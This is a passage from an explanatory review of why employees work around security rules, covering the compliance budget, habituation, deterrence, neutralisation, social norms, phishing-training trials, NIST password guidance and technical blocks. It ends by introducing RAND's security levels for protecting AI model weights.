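
The compliance budget concerns how much effort people are willing to make, so it does not require a store of energy that runs out. The inequality used for Daniel contains no such store. Andersson and colleagues describe a similar view from cognitive psychology, in which mental effort feels unpleasant because attention given to one thing is unavailable for something else. People then allocate effort according to what they expect to gain from it. The failure of ego depletion therefore does not rule out a limit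 on how much effort people are willing to make.

The replications are still weak evidence against the compliance budget, even though they don't refute it. Participants in the study by Vohs and colleagues found the hard tasks effortful and frustrating, yet were just as motivated as everyone else to do well on the next one. If a few minutes of annoying work reduced willingness in general, their motivation should have dropped at least slightly. A defender of the budget could answer that students in an experiment have nothing else to do, whereas Daniel has claims to settle and resents the interruption. That is plausible, and it changes the explanation from effort in general to effort that keeps people from their work.

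### Habituation

Compliance can also decline through habituation, in which people's response to a frequently repeated signal weakens until they stop noticing it. Suppose a mail program displays "Are you sure you want to send this outside the company?" every time Daniel writes to an assessor. He reads the question carefully for the first few days. After several hundred repetitions, he clicks "Yes" before he has taken in the words, even on the day he attaches the wrong customer's file. He no longer decides whether reading the question is worth the trouble, even if he isn't tired or annoyed.

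Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered from one day to the next. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their phones. These users heeded the warnings less often as the weeks passed, but those whose warnings varied in appearance remained considerably more careful.

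The overnight recovery is not clear evidence of a compliance budget, because habituation to a prompt could also make violations increase during the day and fall again by morning. Varying the prompt's appearance is a better way to distinguish the two explanations than looking at the timing. A new colour scheme doesn't reduce the effort that security requires, so if it restores compliance, people had probably stopped paying attention to the prompt.

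Habituation also explains a narrower range of behavior than a compliance budget would. People who get used to dismissing harmless update notices may also dismiss a serious warning that looks similar. But habituation doesn't explain why changing a password at 11:00 would make Daniel skip encryption at 16:30, or why people use deliberate workarounds such as Jessica's email, which she would have had to think about. It mainly explains why people approve things they would have refused if they had looked, and adding another prompt is a poor remedy for that.

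### A test that could settle it

To test whether the burdens of different rules add up, researchers would have to vary the burden of one set of rules at random and measure compliance with an unrelated rule. Daniel's employer could do this without making anyone's job harder by choosing half of its claims handlers at random, giving them a password manager and a longer time before their screens lock, and leaving the encryption rule unchanged. It could then use mail records to compare the share of customers' files each group encrypted. Because the groups were chosen at random, urgent deadlines and careless people should be about equally common in both.

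Fewer log-ins also save people time and may improve their opinion of the security department out of gratitude. A third group could therefore save the same amount of time through something unrelated to security, such as a shorter expenses form. If that group also encrypted more files, the cause would probably be time or general tiredness rather than a budget specific to security. To look for a threshold, the company could give each employee a different security load each week, in random order, and see whether compliance declined steadily or dropped suddenly as the load rose.

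Two further changes would help to identify the mechanism:

| Change made at random | Accumulating cost | Emptied store | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer log-ins and password changes | More files encrypted | More files encrypted | No difference |
| A heavy load, but more at stake in the file | Compliance recovers | Little recovery | Little recovery if people don't notice the stakes |
| The same load, but a new design for the encryption prompt | No difference | No difference | Compliance recovers |

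The emptied store in the table refers to the original theory of depletion. The revised theory, in which people save energy for what matters, would make the same predictions as accumulating cost, and a security manager would see little practical difference between them.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 70% of handlers with the usual load encrypted a given file and a lighter load raised this to 80%, the company would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 75% to 80%, it would need about 1,100 in each group. Observing each person many times would reduce these numbers, but a company with 60 claims handlers might still detect no effect even if the compliance budget were real.

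The fatigue surveys and Posey and Shoss's diary study did not randomly vary security demands. Kim and Marett did vary them, but measured burnout and intentions rather than compliance with a separate rule. *Running on Empty* (Ziegelmayer and Goethals, 2026) proposes experiments that would vary how often security tasks occur and how complicated they are, then observe compliance and ways of coping such as sharing passwords. The experiments had not yet been run when the paper was presented. They would test whether the burden accumulates across rules only if they measured compliance with a rule other than the one made more burdensome. Otherwise, a fall in compliance might only mean that people avoid a rule when it becomes harder to follow.

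## Do other explanations fit the evidence as well?

Hannu, a manager at a small company, is on a business trip when a co-worker needs a file from his computer. The company forbids password sharing and requires security training, but he gives the co-worker his password to save a lot of time. He may have used up his compliance budget, or he may be tired of passwords. But he may also expect no punishment, have an excuse ready, be doing what all his co-workers do, see no danger, or not know how to share just that file.

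Hannu appears in a survey scenario in *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010). To make the scenarios realistic, the researchers asked security experts at Finnish organisations which violations were most common, and 14 of the 54 who replied mentioned password sharing.

### Fear of punishment

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people break fewer rules when they expect punishment to be likely, severe and swift. Likelihood and severity are the p and S in the inequality used for Daniel. If they alone explained workarounds, Hannu would share his password whenever he expected no trouble, however many other security demands he had faced. Catching more people who shared passwords would reduce sharing, while abolishing unrelated rules would have no effect on it.

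*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 observations. Compliance had a correlation of 0.33 with the perceived likelihood of formal punishment and 0.29 with its severity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with severity was weaker for non-malicious violations (0.24) than for those that were at least partly malicious (0.40). Trang and Brendel suggest that people who mean no harm may not consider the punishment at all. The correlation with likelihood did not differ significantly between the two kinds of violation, so employers would probably reduce workarounds more by detecting them than by threatening harsher penalties.

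Deterrence did worse when researchers tested it alongside other explanations. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, surveyed 615 employees of a multinational company in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six randomly assigned scenarios and rated how likely they were to act as the character did. Neither formal punishment nor other people's disapproval had a significant effect in a model that also included shame, excuses and moral beliefs. Believing that the act was wrong had the largest effect (−0.47), but this is less informative than it looks because people who call something wrong seldom say they would do it.

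Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge researchers to examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory directly. One assumption is that employees think about the punishment when they break a rule. Hannu may not think about it while a colleague is waiting on the phone.

### A good excuse

People who accept a rule in general may still break it if they can justify doing so. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called this neutralisation in 1957, because the excuse cancels the guilt that would otherwise hold a person back. Siponen and Vance tested six kinds of excuse. Hannu might tell himself that the work has to get done, that nobody will be harmed, or that he has followed the rules all year and is entitled to an exception.

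Employees rated how far they agreed with such excuses and how likely they would be to do what the character had done. Agreement that getting work done justifies a violation correlated at 0.66 with the intention to commit one, and agreement with excuses of necessity, such as a tight deadline, correlated at 0.57. The correlation for formal punishment was much weaker, at −0.28.

The comparison overstates how well excuses explain violations, because agreeing that it is all right to break a security policy to get a job done nearly answers the question about Hannu. Another item was about whether it is less wrong to break a policy that takes too much time to follow. An employee could agree because the company's policy does take too much time, and then the questionnaire would partly measure the burden of the rule. The questionnaire also can't show whether people find the excuse before or after the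 violation.

Vestman (2020) reached a more sceptical conclusion in a doctoral dissertation that Siponen supervised. Her results support the view that employees do not necessarily use these excuses to justify their violations, and some may see nothing that needs justifying.

If excuses cause violations, an employer should be able to reduce password sharing by discrediting the excuses for it, even if the approved way to share a file stays as slow as before. Neither the compliance budget nor security fatigue predicts this.

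### What colleagues and managers do

In another of Siponen and Vance's scenarios, a newly hired manager leaves her computer logged in because her boss has told her to let other employees use the account. A theory about her tolerance for effort would leave out the main reason for her behavior, which is her boss's instruction. Social norms work through what colleagues do and what they and managers expect. At the energy company, for example, some managers accepted password sharing.

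If norms explain workarounds, violations should cluster in particular teams, and new employees should pick them up in their first weeks, before security fatigue could set in. Becker and colleagues found large differences between divisions of one company, which fits the first prediction. But divisions also do different work, so the rules may obstruct some more than others.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls*, pooled 183 studies and found that informal controls, meaning shared norms and self-control, were generally more effective than formal ones such as sanctions. The effect of informal controls also varied less between countries and types of policy. Formal controls still mattered, partly because they shaped the informal ones. A company that visibly acts on password sharing may deter some employees and also change what employees think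 is normal.

Most of this evidence depends on what employees believe about their colleagues. People who share passwords may assume that everyone does, which would make norms look more influential than they are.

### Unreal threats and unfamiliar rules

According to protection motivation theory, people decide whether to take a precaution by first judging how serious and likely the threat is. They then judge whether the precaution works, whether they can manage it and how much of a burden it is. Hannu trusts his co-worker and may not picture a thief, so he sees nothing to protect himself against. If this theory is right, a convincing demonstration of the threat should change his behaviour even if he is busy, and employees should be careful with some rules and careless with others, depending on the danger they see.

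The employees Vance and colleagues surveyed distinguished between violations. They rated the likelihood of sharing a password at 2.73 on average, compared with 1.31 for using a memory stick from an unknown source. Perceived danger could explain the difference, but so could usefulness, since using an unknown memory stick rarely helps employees finish work on time.

Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2023) combined 383 studies in *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*. They found that people's confidence in a precaution and in their own ability to take it were better predictors of their motivation to protect themselves than the perceived threat was. So telling Hannu frightening stories about stolen passwords would probably achieve less than showing him something he could do instead.

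Hannu may not know the rule. An employee who has never heard of a rule is as likely to break it when work is quiet as when it is busy, and probably won't hide it. Hannu may also know the rule but break it because he doesn't know how to give someone access to a single file. In either case, having to log in less often would not help him follow the rule.

Ignorance of the rule looks like a poor general explanation for workarounds. Vance and colleagues added a sentence to randomly chosen scenarios saying that the character knew the act was a violation. This made no significant difference to respondents' answers, although many of them may have known the rule anyway. A meta-analysis by Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) also suggests that training changes what people know more than what they do.

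### How the predictors compare

Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, made it possible to compare most of these explanations on one scale. The three researchers, who later interviewed professionals about fatigue with security policies, pooled 25 studies of compliance and sorted 105 measures into 17 categories. For nine of these, they could also compare studies that asked about a company's security policy in general with studies that asked about a specific rule, such as one on backups or internet use. The most relevant are:

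| What the employee believes | All studies | General policy | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people expect me to comply | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| The company would detect a violation | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| The precaution works | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| I am able to comply | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| The threat is serious | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Complying costs me time and effort | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
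| Punishment would be severe | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Across all the studies, norms predicted compliance much better than cost did. Squaring the figure for cost suggests it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in compliance between employees. For specific rules, however, cost had the second-strongest relationship with compliance of the nine categories, and norms fell to sixth. The falls for norms, detection and severity were statistically significant, but the small rise for cost was not.

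The last column is probably the better guide to workarounds, because Hannu breaks a specific rule at a specific moment. People asked about security policy in general may think about what a good employee does, while people asked about a particular step are more likely to remember how long it takes. Still, the figures for specific rules are rough, because the pooled figure for cost comes from only six results, which varied more than chance would explain.

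The employee's attitude to complying ranked highest overall, at 0.57. This explains little by itself, since a tiresome rule can give a person a poor attitude.

Other reviews reach different conclusions about cost. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* classes it as a reliable but weak predictor, alongside norms and sanctions. Lowry and colleagues found costs "as currently measured" ineffective, but found that "maladaptive rewards", the benefits of not taking a precaution, strongly reduced the motivation to take it. Time could count as either. Hannu could see the same minutes as a cost of using the approved route or as a reward for giving out his password. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect how researchers word their questions.

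None of the 17 categories measured how many other security demands an employee had already met, so an ordinary cost-benefit account would fit the figures as well as the compliance budget does. The ranking also leaves out studies of violations and has no category for excuses, so it can't show whether neutralisation is stronger than cost.

### What pooled answers can and cannot show

Pooling many surveys makes it less likely that a correlation is a fluke of one company or questionnaire, but it doesn't show what causes the correlation. Employees who follow a rule get used to it and may come to find it easy. That would produce the same negative correlation between perceived burden and compliance as if burdensome rules made people less likely to comply.

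Pooling surveys also keeps any bias they share. In most of them, the same person reports both the supposed cause and the behaviour within a few minutes. For example, Adomako, Mumuni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Drivers of Information Security Policy Compliance Among Contingent Employees*, surveyed 688 temporary staff at universities in Ghana about seven things, including norms, punishment, detection and their intention to comply. Every pair was positively correlated, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.62. All seven may really be related, but the correlations would look much the same if respondents wanted to seem conscientious or tended to agree with whatever they read.

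Of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues pooled, 21 measured intended compliance and five measured actual compliance (one study did both). To measure actual compliance, those five used statements such as "I comply with the policy". Blythe, Coventry and Little (2015), in *Unpacking security policy compliance*, cite research in which intention accounted for only a third of the variation in behaviour. They also object to treating compliance as a single behaviour, because policies differ between organisations and employees asked whether they comply may think of different tasks, such as using passwords or locking the filing cabinet. Their interviews with 20 employees of two research institutions suggested that people's reasons differ from one security task to the next.

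Results can also depend on where the studies took place. Trang and Brendel found that the likelihood of punishment had a correlation of 0.56 with compliance in countries where people readily accept unequal power, such as China, but 0.29 in countries where they do not, such as the United States. A pooled average would not accurately describe either group.

### The same people over four weeks

A more basic limitation is that these surveys compare different people, whereas the compliance budget and neutralisation both describe what happens within one person. Differences between people can run in the opposite direction to changes within each person. Suppose Anna complies with 95% of security demands on light days and 85% on heavy ones, while Ben complies with 70% and 60%. If Anna has four heavy days in a five-day week and Ben has one, she averages 87% and he averages 68%. A survey would show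 that the employee with the heavier load complied more, even though heavy days made both of them comply less.

To get round this problem, Cram, D'Arcy and Benlian used experience sampling in *Time Will Tell* (2024). In this method, researchers question the same people repeatedly as they go about their lives. The study followed employees for four weeks to test a version of neutralisation theory about changes within a person. Researchers can use this method to test whether someone is more likely to break a rule when an excuse seems more convincing to them than usual, rather than whether people who like excuses break more rules. The results supported applying the theory to changes within a person.

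Differences between people still matter, since some are more careful than others all month. But a company that sorted its staff into careful and careless types would miss the changes within each person. *Fridays bring the frivolity*, an announcement from TU Darmstadt, the German university where Benlian works, presents the method as a way to discover why people are careless with data at some times and not at others.

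The announcement's title suggests that violations follow a weekly pattern. More violations on Fridays would fit a compliance budget that recovers over the weekend but not fully overnight. They would fit neutralisation equally well, because by Friday employees can justify a violation by telling themselves they have been good all week. Friday deadlines or managers leaving early could also explain the pattern.

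*Now and Later?* applies the same comparison to security fatigue, using three surveys of workers over seven months. It compares differences between people in the first survey with changes within people across all three. Surveys spaced that far apart are better suited to detecting disillusionment that grows slowly than to detecting the depletion of a compliance budget, which might happen within a day.

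### One shared password, seven remedies

Each explanation gives Hannu a different reason for sharing his password, and so recommends that his employer do something different:

| Explanation | Why he shares the password | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance budget | The approved route is one demand too many | Make that route quicker, or remove other demands |
| Security fatigue | He is sick of passwords and has stopped weighing the risk | Take the decision away from him, and don't send another reminder |
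| Deterrence | He expects no trouble | Detect shared log-ins and respond every time |
| Neutralisation | Helping a colleague seems to excuse it | Explain why that excuse fails |
| Social norms | His boss and colleagues do the same | Have managers stop asking for passwords and lending their own |
| Protection motivation | He sees no danger in a trusted co-worker | Show him what else the password opens and what he could do instead |
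| Lack of knowledge or skill | He doesn't know the rule, or how to share one file | Teach him |

An employer can't tell from the shared password which row applies. It could learn more by asking Hannu what sharing the file properly would have involved. If he describes a form that takes three days, teaching him the rule again is pointless. If he has no idea, the approved way may already be quick enough.

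### Where the explanations fit together

Several of the rival explanations can describe parts of the same decision. The inequality already includes punishment and awareness of the threat, and colleagues' disapproval can count as another punishment.

Accounting for excuses requires an extra term, G, for the guilt a person would feel about breaking the rule. If G is 2 for Daniel, the benefit, expected sanction and guilt at 16:30 add up to 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. This is more than the weighted cost of 7.6, so he encrypts the second file after all. If an excuse removes the guilt, the total falls to 6 and he sends the file unencrypted. At 09:30 the same excuse would have made no difference, because the weighted cost was only 4.4. The violation in this example therefore requires both a heavy load and an excuse. The load may also make an excuse such as "this rule takes too long" easier to believe, because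 the excuse is more plausible when it is true.

Excuses and sanctions also seem to affect each other. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) reports a survey of 246 British employees about removable devices and unsafe links. Excuses weakened the effect of sanctions on the intention to comply, and strict sanctions counteracted the effect of excuses.

### Where they conflict

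The explanations conflict when an employer has to choose a remedy. Monitoring may deter Hannu but also add to his load. Strict punishment for breaking a rule he cannot reasonably follow may give him the new excuse that the people who wrote the rule are unreasonable. Under protection motivation theory, the remedy is to tell employees more about threats and precautions, but Cram and colleagues' interviews on fatigue suggest that this may wear them out.

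If employees share passwords because the approved route is slow, they should soon stop once it becomes fast, but if they share them because helpful colleagues are expected to, the habit should continue. The hospital survey by Hassidim and colleagues fits the first explanation better, since most interns who used other people's log-ins said they had no account of their own. However, the study didn't test whether interns stopped doing this once they were given accounts.

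Neutralisation, unlike security fatigue, assumes that an employee would feel guilty about breaking a rule, because he needs an excuse only if he still accepts it. An employee who has become convinced, after years of password changes, that the rule is pointless has no guilt to relieve, so arguing with his excuses would not address the reason he stopped complying.

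## What makes workarounds rarer?

Hannu's employer could make the approved way of sharing a file quicker, convince him that sharing his password is dangerous, punish him for sharing it, or install a technical block that stops him. Researchers have tested these remedies unevenly. The largest trials test phishing training and count clicks on fake emails, which are mistakes rather than workarounds. Studies of quicker log-ins mostly measure the time saved. Few studies have counted workarounds before and after a change, so much of the evidence is indirect.

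### Quicker log-ins

Single sign-on lets people log in once and then open many applications without a separate password for each. Some hospitals combine it with a badge reader, so a clinician types a password at the start of a shift and then only taps a badge.

Gellert, Crouch and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical impact and value of workstation single sign-on*, timed log-ins at six American hospitals before and after single sign-on was introduced. The first log-in of a shift slowed from 29.3 to 34.6 seconds, but later ones took only 16.4. Over a week, the 2,256 users saved 168 hours in total, which is valuable to a hospital but comes to about four and a half minutes each. If clinicians liked the system, it was probably because they had fewer passwords to remember as well as because it saved them time.

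Gellert and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fontaine and others, which found that badge log-ins reduced inappropriate sharing of log-ins. This is the most direct evidence that making a rule easier to follow reduces a workaround, although Gellert and colleagues describe the earlier research on single sign-on as self-reported or qualitative. They also cite researchers who observed people at work and found that single sign-on did not always suit areas where staff work together.

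In *Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On*, Gellert, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied 55 hospitals in Britain and Ireland. Observers with stopwatches found that desktop log-ins took 60.5% less time on average after single sign-on was introduced. Three of the authors worked for Imprivata, which makes the system. Clinicians had commonly shared log-ins and been reluctant to log off before the change, but the study was designed to measure time, not how far these habits declined.

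The researchers also calculated the savings as if everyone had previously logged in properly. A nurse who used to work in a colleague's open session spent no time logging in, so even tapping a badge is extra work for her. To replace a workaround, an official method has to compete with the workaround, which is harder than being faster than the old official method.

Single sign-on also makes each log-in more valuable to a thief. The hospitals connected 17 to 152 applications to it, and after a clinician's first log-in of a shift, her badge alone could open a desktop for four to 13 hours. If she lends her badge during that time, the borrower can use every application her log-in opens.

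### Fewer forced password changes

An employer can also remove a demand. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit organisations from making people change their passwords periodically, which the previous edition only advised against. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence of compromise. The guidelines also prohibit composition rules, such as requiring a capital letter and a symbol.

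NIST reasons that people respond to composition rules predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" if the system requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers can guess these too. Analyses of leaked passwords showed that composition rules helped less than experts had expected. The rules also made passwords much harder to use and remember. NIST writes that when requirements go beyond those it recommends, "users often work around these restrictions counterproductively".

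Forced password changes have a similar weakness. NIST's FAQ on the previous edition, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, explains that people tend to alter the old password in common ways, so an attacker who has it can try the same alterations. People also have less reason to choose a strong password if they know they will soon have to replace it.

NIST makes up for the abolished rules by requiring more of the system. It must limit wrong guesses, reject passwords that are common or have leaked, and let people use password managers. People still have to make some effort, since a password must have at least 15 characters if it is an account's only protection, or at least eight if they also need a second proof of identity, such as a security token.

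NIST also adjusts the burden on users to the risk. At its middle security level, it recommends ending a session after at most an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, the limit is 15 minutes, the same interval that annoyed NIST's own staff in the diary study.

Leaked passwords show what people choose under a rule, but not whether people who no longer have to change passwords become more willing to encrypt files, as the compliance budget predicts. Ending mandatory changes saves time either way, but many employers may not realise they can do so. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on a draft of NIST's guidelines, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended password expiry.

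### An official route that works

A faster log-in would help Jessica little, because she may have to wait a week for someone to correct the permissions. Her employer could give the team access immediately, let it expire after a few days and have someone review it afterwards. Other companies might need to buy encrypted memory sticks large enough for the files, and a hospital could create interns' accounts before their first shift.

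The interviews at the energy company and the survey of medical staff suggest that such changes would help, but neither study tested them. A hospital could test them by creating accounts early in a random half of its departments and comparing how often people in each half used someone else's log-in.

Reviewing access after granting it is safe only if the organisation can repair any harm done in the meantime. Withdrawing a permission doesn't recover a file that someone has already copied elsewhere. For data whose loss would be disastrous, the organisation would do better to have enough reviewers to approve requests quickly than to grant access before review.

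### Phishing training in a hospital system

Employers more often try to change what staff know. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, in 2023. The hospital assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link saw a lesson. It was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to that email. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

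The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more, as 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The hospital also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Every group had taken the course, so this comparison would miss any lasting effect. But a course that taught people to recognise phishing would probably have worked best in the first few weeks.

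People completed only 24% of the training sessions that followed a click, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one and didn't finish it, but people who complete a lesson voluntarily may be more careful to begin with. Among people whose lessons were pages to read, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing, perhaps because only people who keep clicking receive several lessons.

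Ho and colleagues found no sign that people closed the lessons because of security fatigue. Employees completed 23% of the lessons they received after their first failure and 24% of later ones. This is evidence against the assumption that repetition always wears people out, but one email a month is a light load, and only people who had failed again received a later lesson. The researchers think people ignored the lessons mainly because security was a secondary task.

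Other large studies have found effects that differ in size and even direction. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant and could make them more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months among more than 1,300 employees, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully rule out other influences. For example, the failure rate varied with hiring and holidays. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

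Ho and colleagues' results show why a fall in the failure rate over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group for comparison. If a company sent a phishing test about vacation in January and one about passwords in August, its failure rate would drop sharply even if nobody had learned anything. The San Diego trial is therefore the better guide to what training adds, at least for a hospital system.

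Training may do even less to reduce workarounds. Someone who clicks on a phishing link has usually failed to notice the danger, which training could in principle help with. But the employees who would email Jessica's archive already knew that it was a serious breach.

### What training uses up

A course takes staff time and adds another security demand. Assuming the annual course at UC San Diego Health took half an hour, it would use about 9,900 hours a year, the working time of five or six full-time employees. By Herley's test, the course would have to prevent enough harm to justify those hours.

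Preparing the training takes time too. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, observed a European company with more than 30,000 employees as it chose and bought a phishing simulation. The process took well over a year and at least €50,000 of staff time, not counting the price of the product. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt during testing because reports and questions from employees overwhelmed its service desk.

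A short email may reduce phishing failures as much as training does. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training slightly reduced failures but did no better than an email warning of consequences for failing again. They take this to mean that people benefit mainly from being reminded that phishing exists. Because the email also contained a threat, deterrence may explain part of its effect.

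### The case for technical blocks

Warnings and punishments work only if people believe in them and remember them at the right moment. The strongest argument for technical enforcement is that it doesn't depend on belief, memory or goodwill. If the mail system blocks unencrypted files from leaving the company, Daniel can't send one at 16:30, however tired he is. The block also stops people who have never heard of the rule, have an excuse ready or mean harm.

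A block can even reduce the effort that security requires. A password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website protects people from forged sites without making them check the address. Ho and colleagues think employers with limited money would probably get more from measures like this, or from physical security keys, than from training. For its highest level of security, NIST requires a log-in that resists phishing without relying on the user's vigilance. The log-in must also use a secret key that nobody can export from the device, so Hannu could not read it to his co-worker over the phone.

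Many employers provide security training but still allow some log-ins with only a password. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals, 82% of whom had received security training from an employer. Yet 23% said their organisation did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password, for all its applications. Yubico and Okta, which produced the survey, sell log-in products and have a commercial interest in this finding.

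### Where the effort goes instead

Hannu's co-worker still needs the file, so if Hannu can't share his password, he may ask the IT department for an exception. When many people do this, the person who approves fifty similar requests a day may stop reading them. The block then depends on that person's attention, which can weaken through habituation like anyone else's.

Having to request access often also gives people a reason to ask for more than they need. If Hannu expects to need the same access again next month, one request for permanent permission takes less effort than ten for temporary permission. This breaks no rule, but the co-worker can then open the whole folder for years.

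Some people get around the block, as clinicians did when they put cups over the sensors that logged them out. Others give up on the system. In *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange*, emergency clinicians said that frequent log-outs discouraged them from using a system that shows patients' records from other organisations, and that one-click access to a record encouraged them. A doctor who doesn't look at the record complies with the log-in rule, but she may miss something that matters to the patient.

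Still others comply and get less done. *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a study of electronic records in Australian hospitals, quotes a doctor who needed 15 minutes to log in to all the necessary systems. A nurse complained that the program shut down even during use and that the IT department would not extend the time limit.

These accounts show that effort can move elsewhere, but not how much of it does. Direct measurements are hard to find. The closest are the analyses of leaked passwords that NIST's guidelines draw on. Systems enforced the composition rules, so everyone complied, but security improved much less than expected. Instead of breaking the rules, people met them with as little effort as possible, using passwords like "Password1!".

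To measure displacement, an employer would have to count what people do instead of the blocked action, as well as what the block stops. Suppose that Daniel's colleagues send 100 unencrypted files a week until the company blocks them. They then encrypt 60, send 25 unencrypted under exceptions, move 10 through personal email accounts and don't send the other 5. Each week, 35 files still travel unprotected, including 10 that the company can no longer see, but its records show violations falling from 100 to zero.

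Even so, 35 is much better than 100, so the company may reasonably keep the block. Displacement is a reason to check what a block achieves and to provide a usable alternative before switching it on. It is a strong argument against a block only when the remaining routes are more dangerous than the blocked one, or when the lost work matters more than the data.

### Learning from the people who break the rule

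An employer can learn from a workaround where its official route fails. *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, a research agenda from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends regular feedback from staff to find out which security measures aren't working and what might work better. One source of ideas is shadow security, the precautions that staff devise for themselves.

Staff will keep reporting security problems if reporting is easy. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout. Their reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload. But it is easier to report a stranger's email than to admit to sharing a password. An employer that wants to hear about workarounds has to promise not to punish people for describing them, and then fix some of the problems so that staff see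 that reporting is useful.

Many companies also appoint security champions, employees who promote security within their own teams. Becker and colleagues argue that companies usually misuse these champions by having them repeat the official policy and watch whether teammates follow it. They think champions should also tell the security department where a rule obstructs work and help negotiate one that people can follow. They recommend recruiting people who question the policy as well as those who obey it, and choosing different kinds of champions for different divisions.

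These recommendations come mainly from surveys and interviews, which can identify the rules that staff find unworkable but don't show that workarounds become rarer once a company has champions or an amnesty. Redesigning the most troublesome rule has somewhat better support, since the evidence on badge log-ins and shared passwords also supports it.

Learning from workarounds also carries risks. A list of ways round a company's security would be useful to a thief, so few people should see it. An amnesty should cover what people have already done and reported honestly, but not permit them to continue. Otherwise, someone stealing data could describe the theft as a workaround. The security department should test a home-made solution before adopting it.

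If the next use of a workaround could cause irreversible damage, the employer should block it immediately and find the affected staff another way to finish their work that day. The employer can study why staff used it afterwards.

### How to audit a rule

An employer needs to know what its rules require of employees before it can decide which to change. Suppose Daniel's company has 200 claims handlers and wants to examine its encryption rule.

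1. Count how often people have to follow the rule. System logs are best, and a one-day diary will do where there are none, but people's estimates are unreliable, as NIST's staff discovered. The claims handlers encrypt 1,200 files a week.
2. Time the task by watching ordinary staff do it, including their mistakes. At three minutes a file, encryption takes 60 hours a week.
3. Time the waits separately, and record the longest as well as the average. Assessors can't open 60 of the archives each week. Most of these cases take an hour to sort out, but a few take two days, and those are probably the ones the handlers remember.
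4. Ask what people do when the rule fails, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. Several handlers say that after the second failed attempt they send the file unencrypted. The company should also ask which jobs people postpone or avoid, because no log will record those.
5. Repeat this for the other rules, estimate how much harm each one prevents, and decide which of them deserve the limited goodwill of the staff.

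The company might find that each handler changes a password six times a year and takes ten minutes each time, which adds up to 200 hours a year across all handlers. Given NIST's reasoning, it can abolish those changes. Encryption takes far more time but protects customers, so the company should keep the rule and automate the work. It can then ask staff to save their effort for tasks that need human judgement, such as checking that someone requesting a customer's file is entitled to see it.

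## What do rules on moving model weights ask of researchers?

Daniel's company could audit its encryption rule by counting the files and timing the work. An AI laboratory could do the same for its transfer rules, the rules and technical limits on moving model weights out of a protected system. Outsiders have much less information. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their rules, but not how often researchers run into them or how long they wait. The most detailed figures come from advisers proposing rules for laboratories to adopt.

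### RAND's five security levels

Later proposals build on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | One thing that changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Screens lock after about 60 seconds without activity |
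| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Researchers cannot make their own copies of the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Phones and laptops stay away from the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Research that needs direct access to the weights moves to an isolated network |

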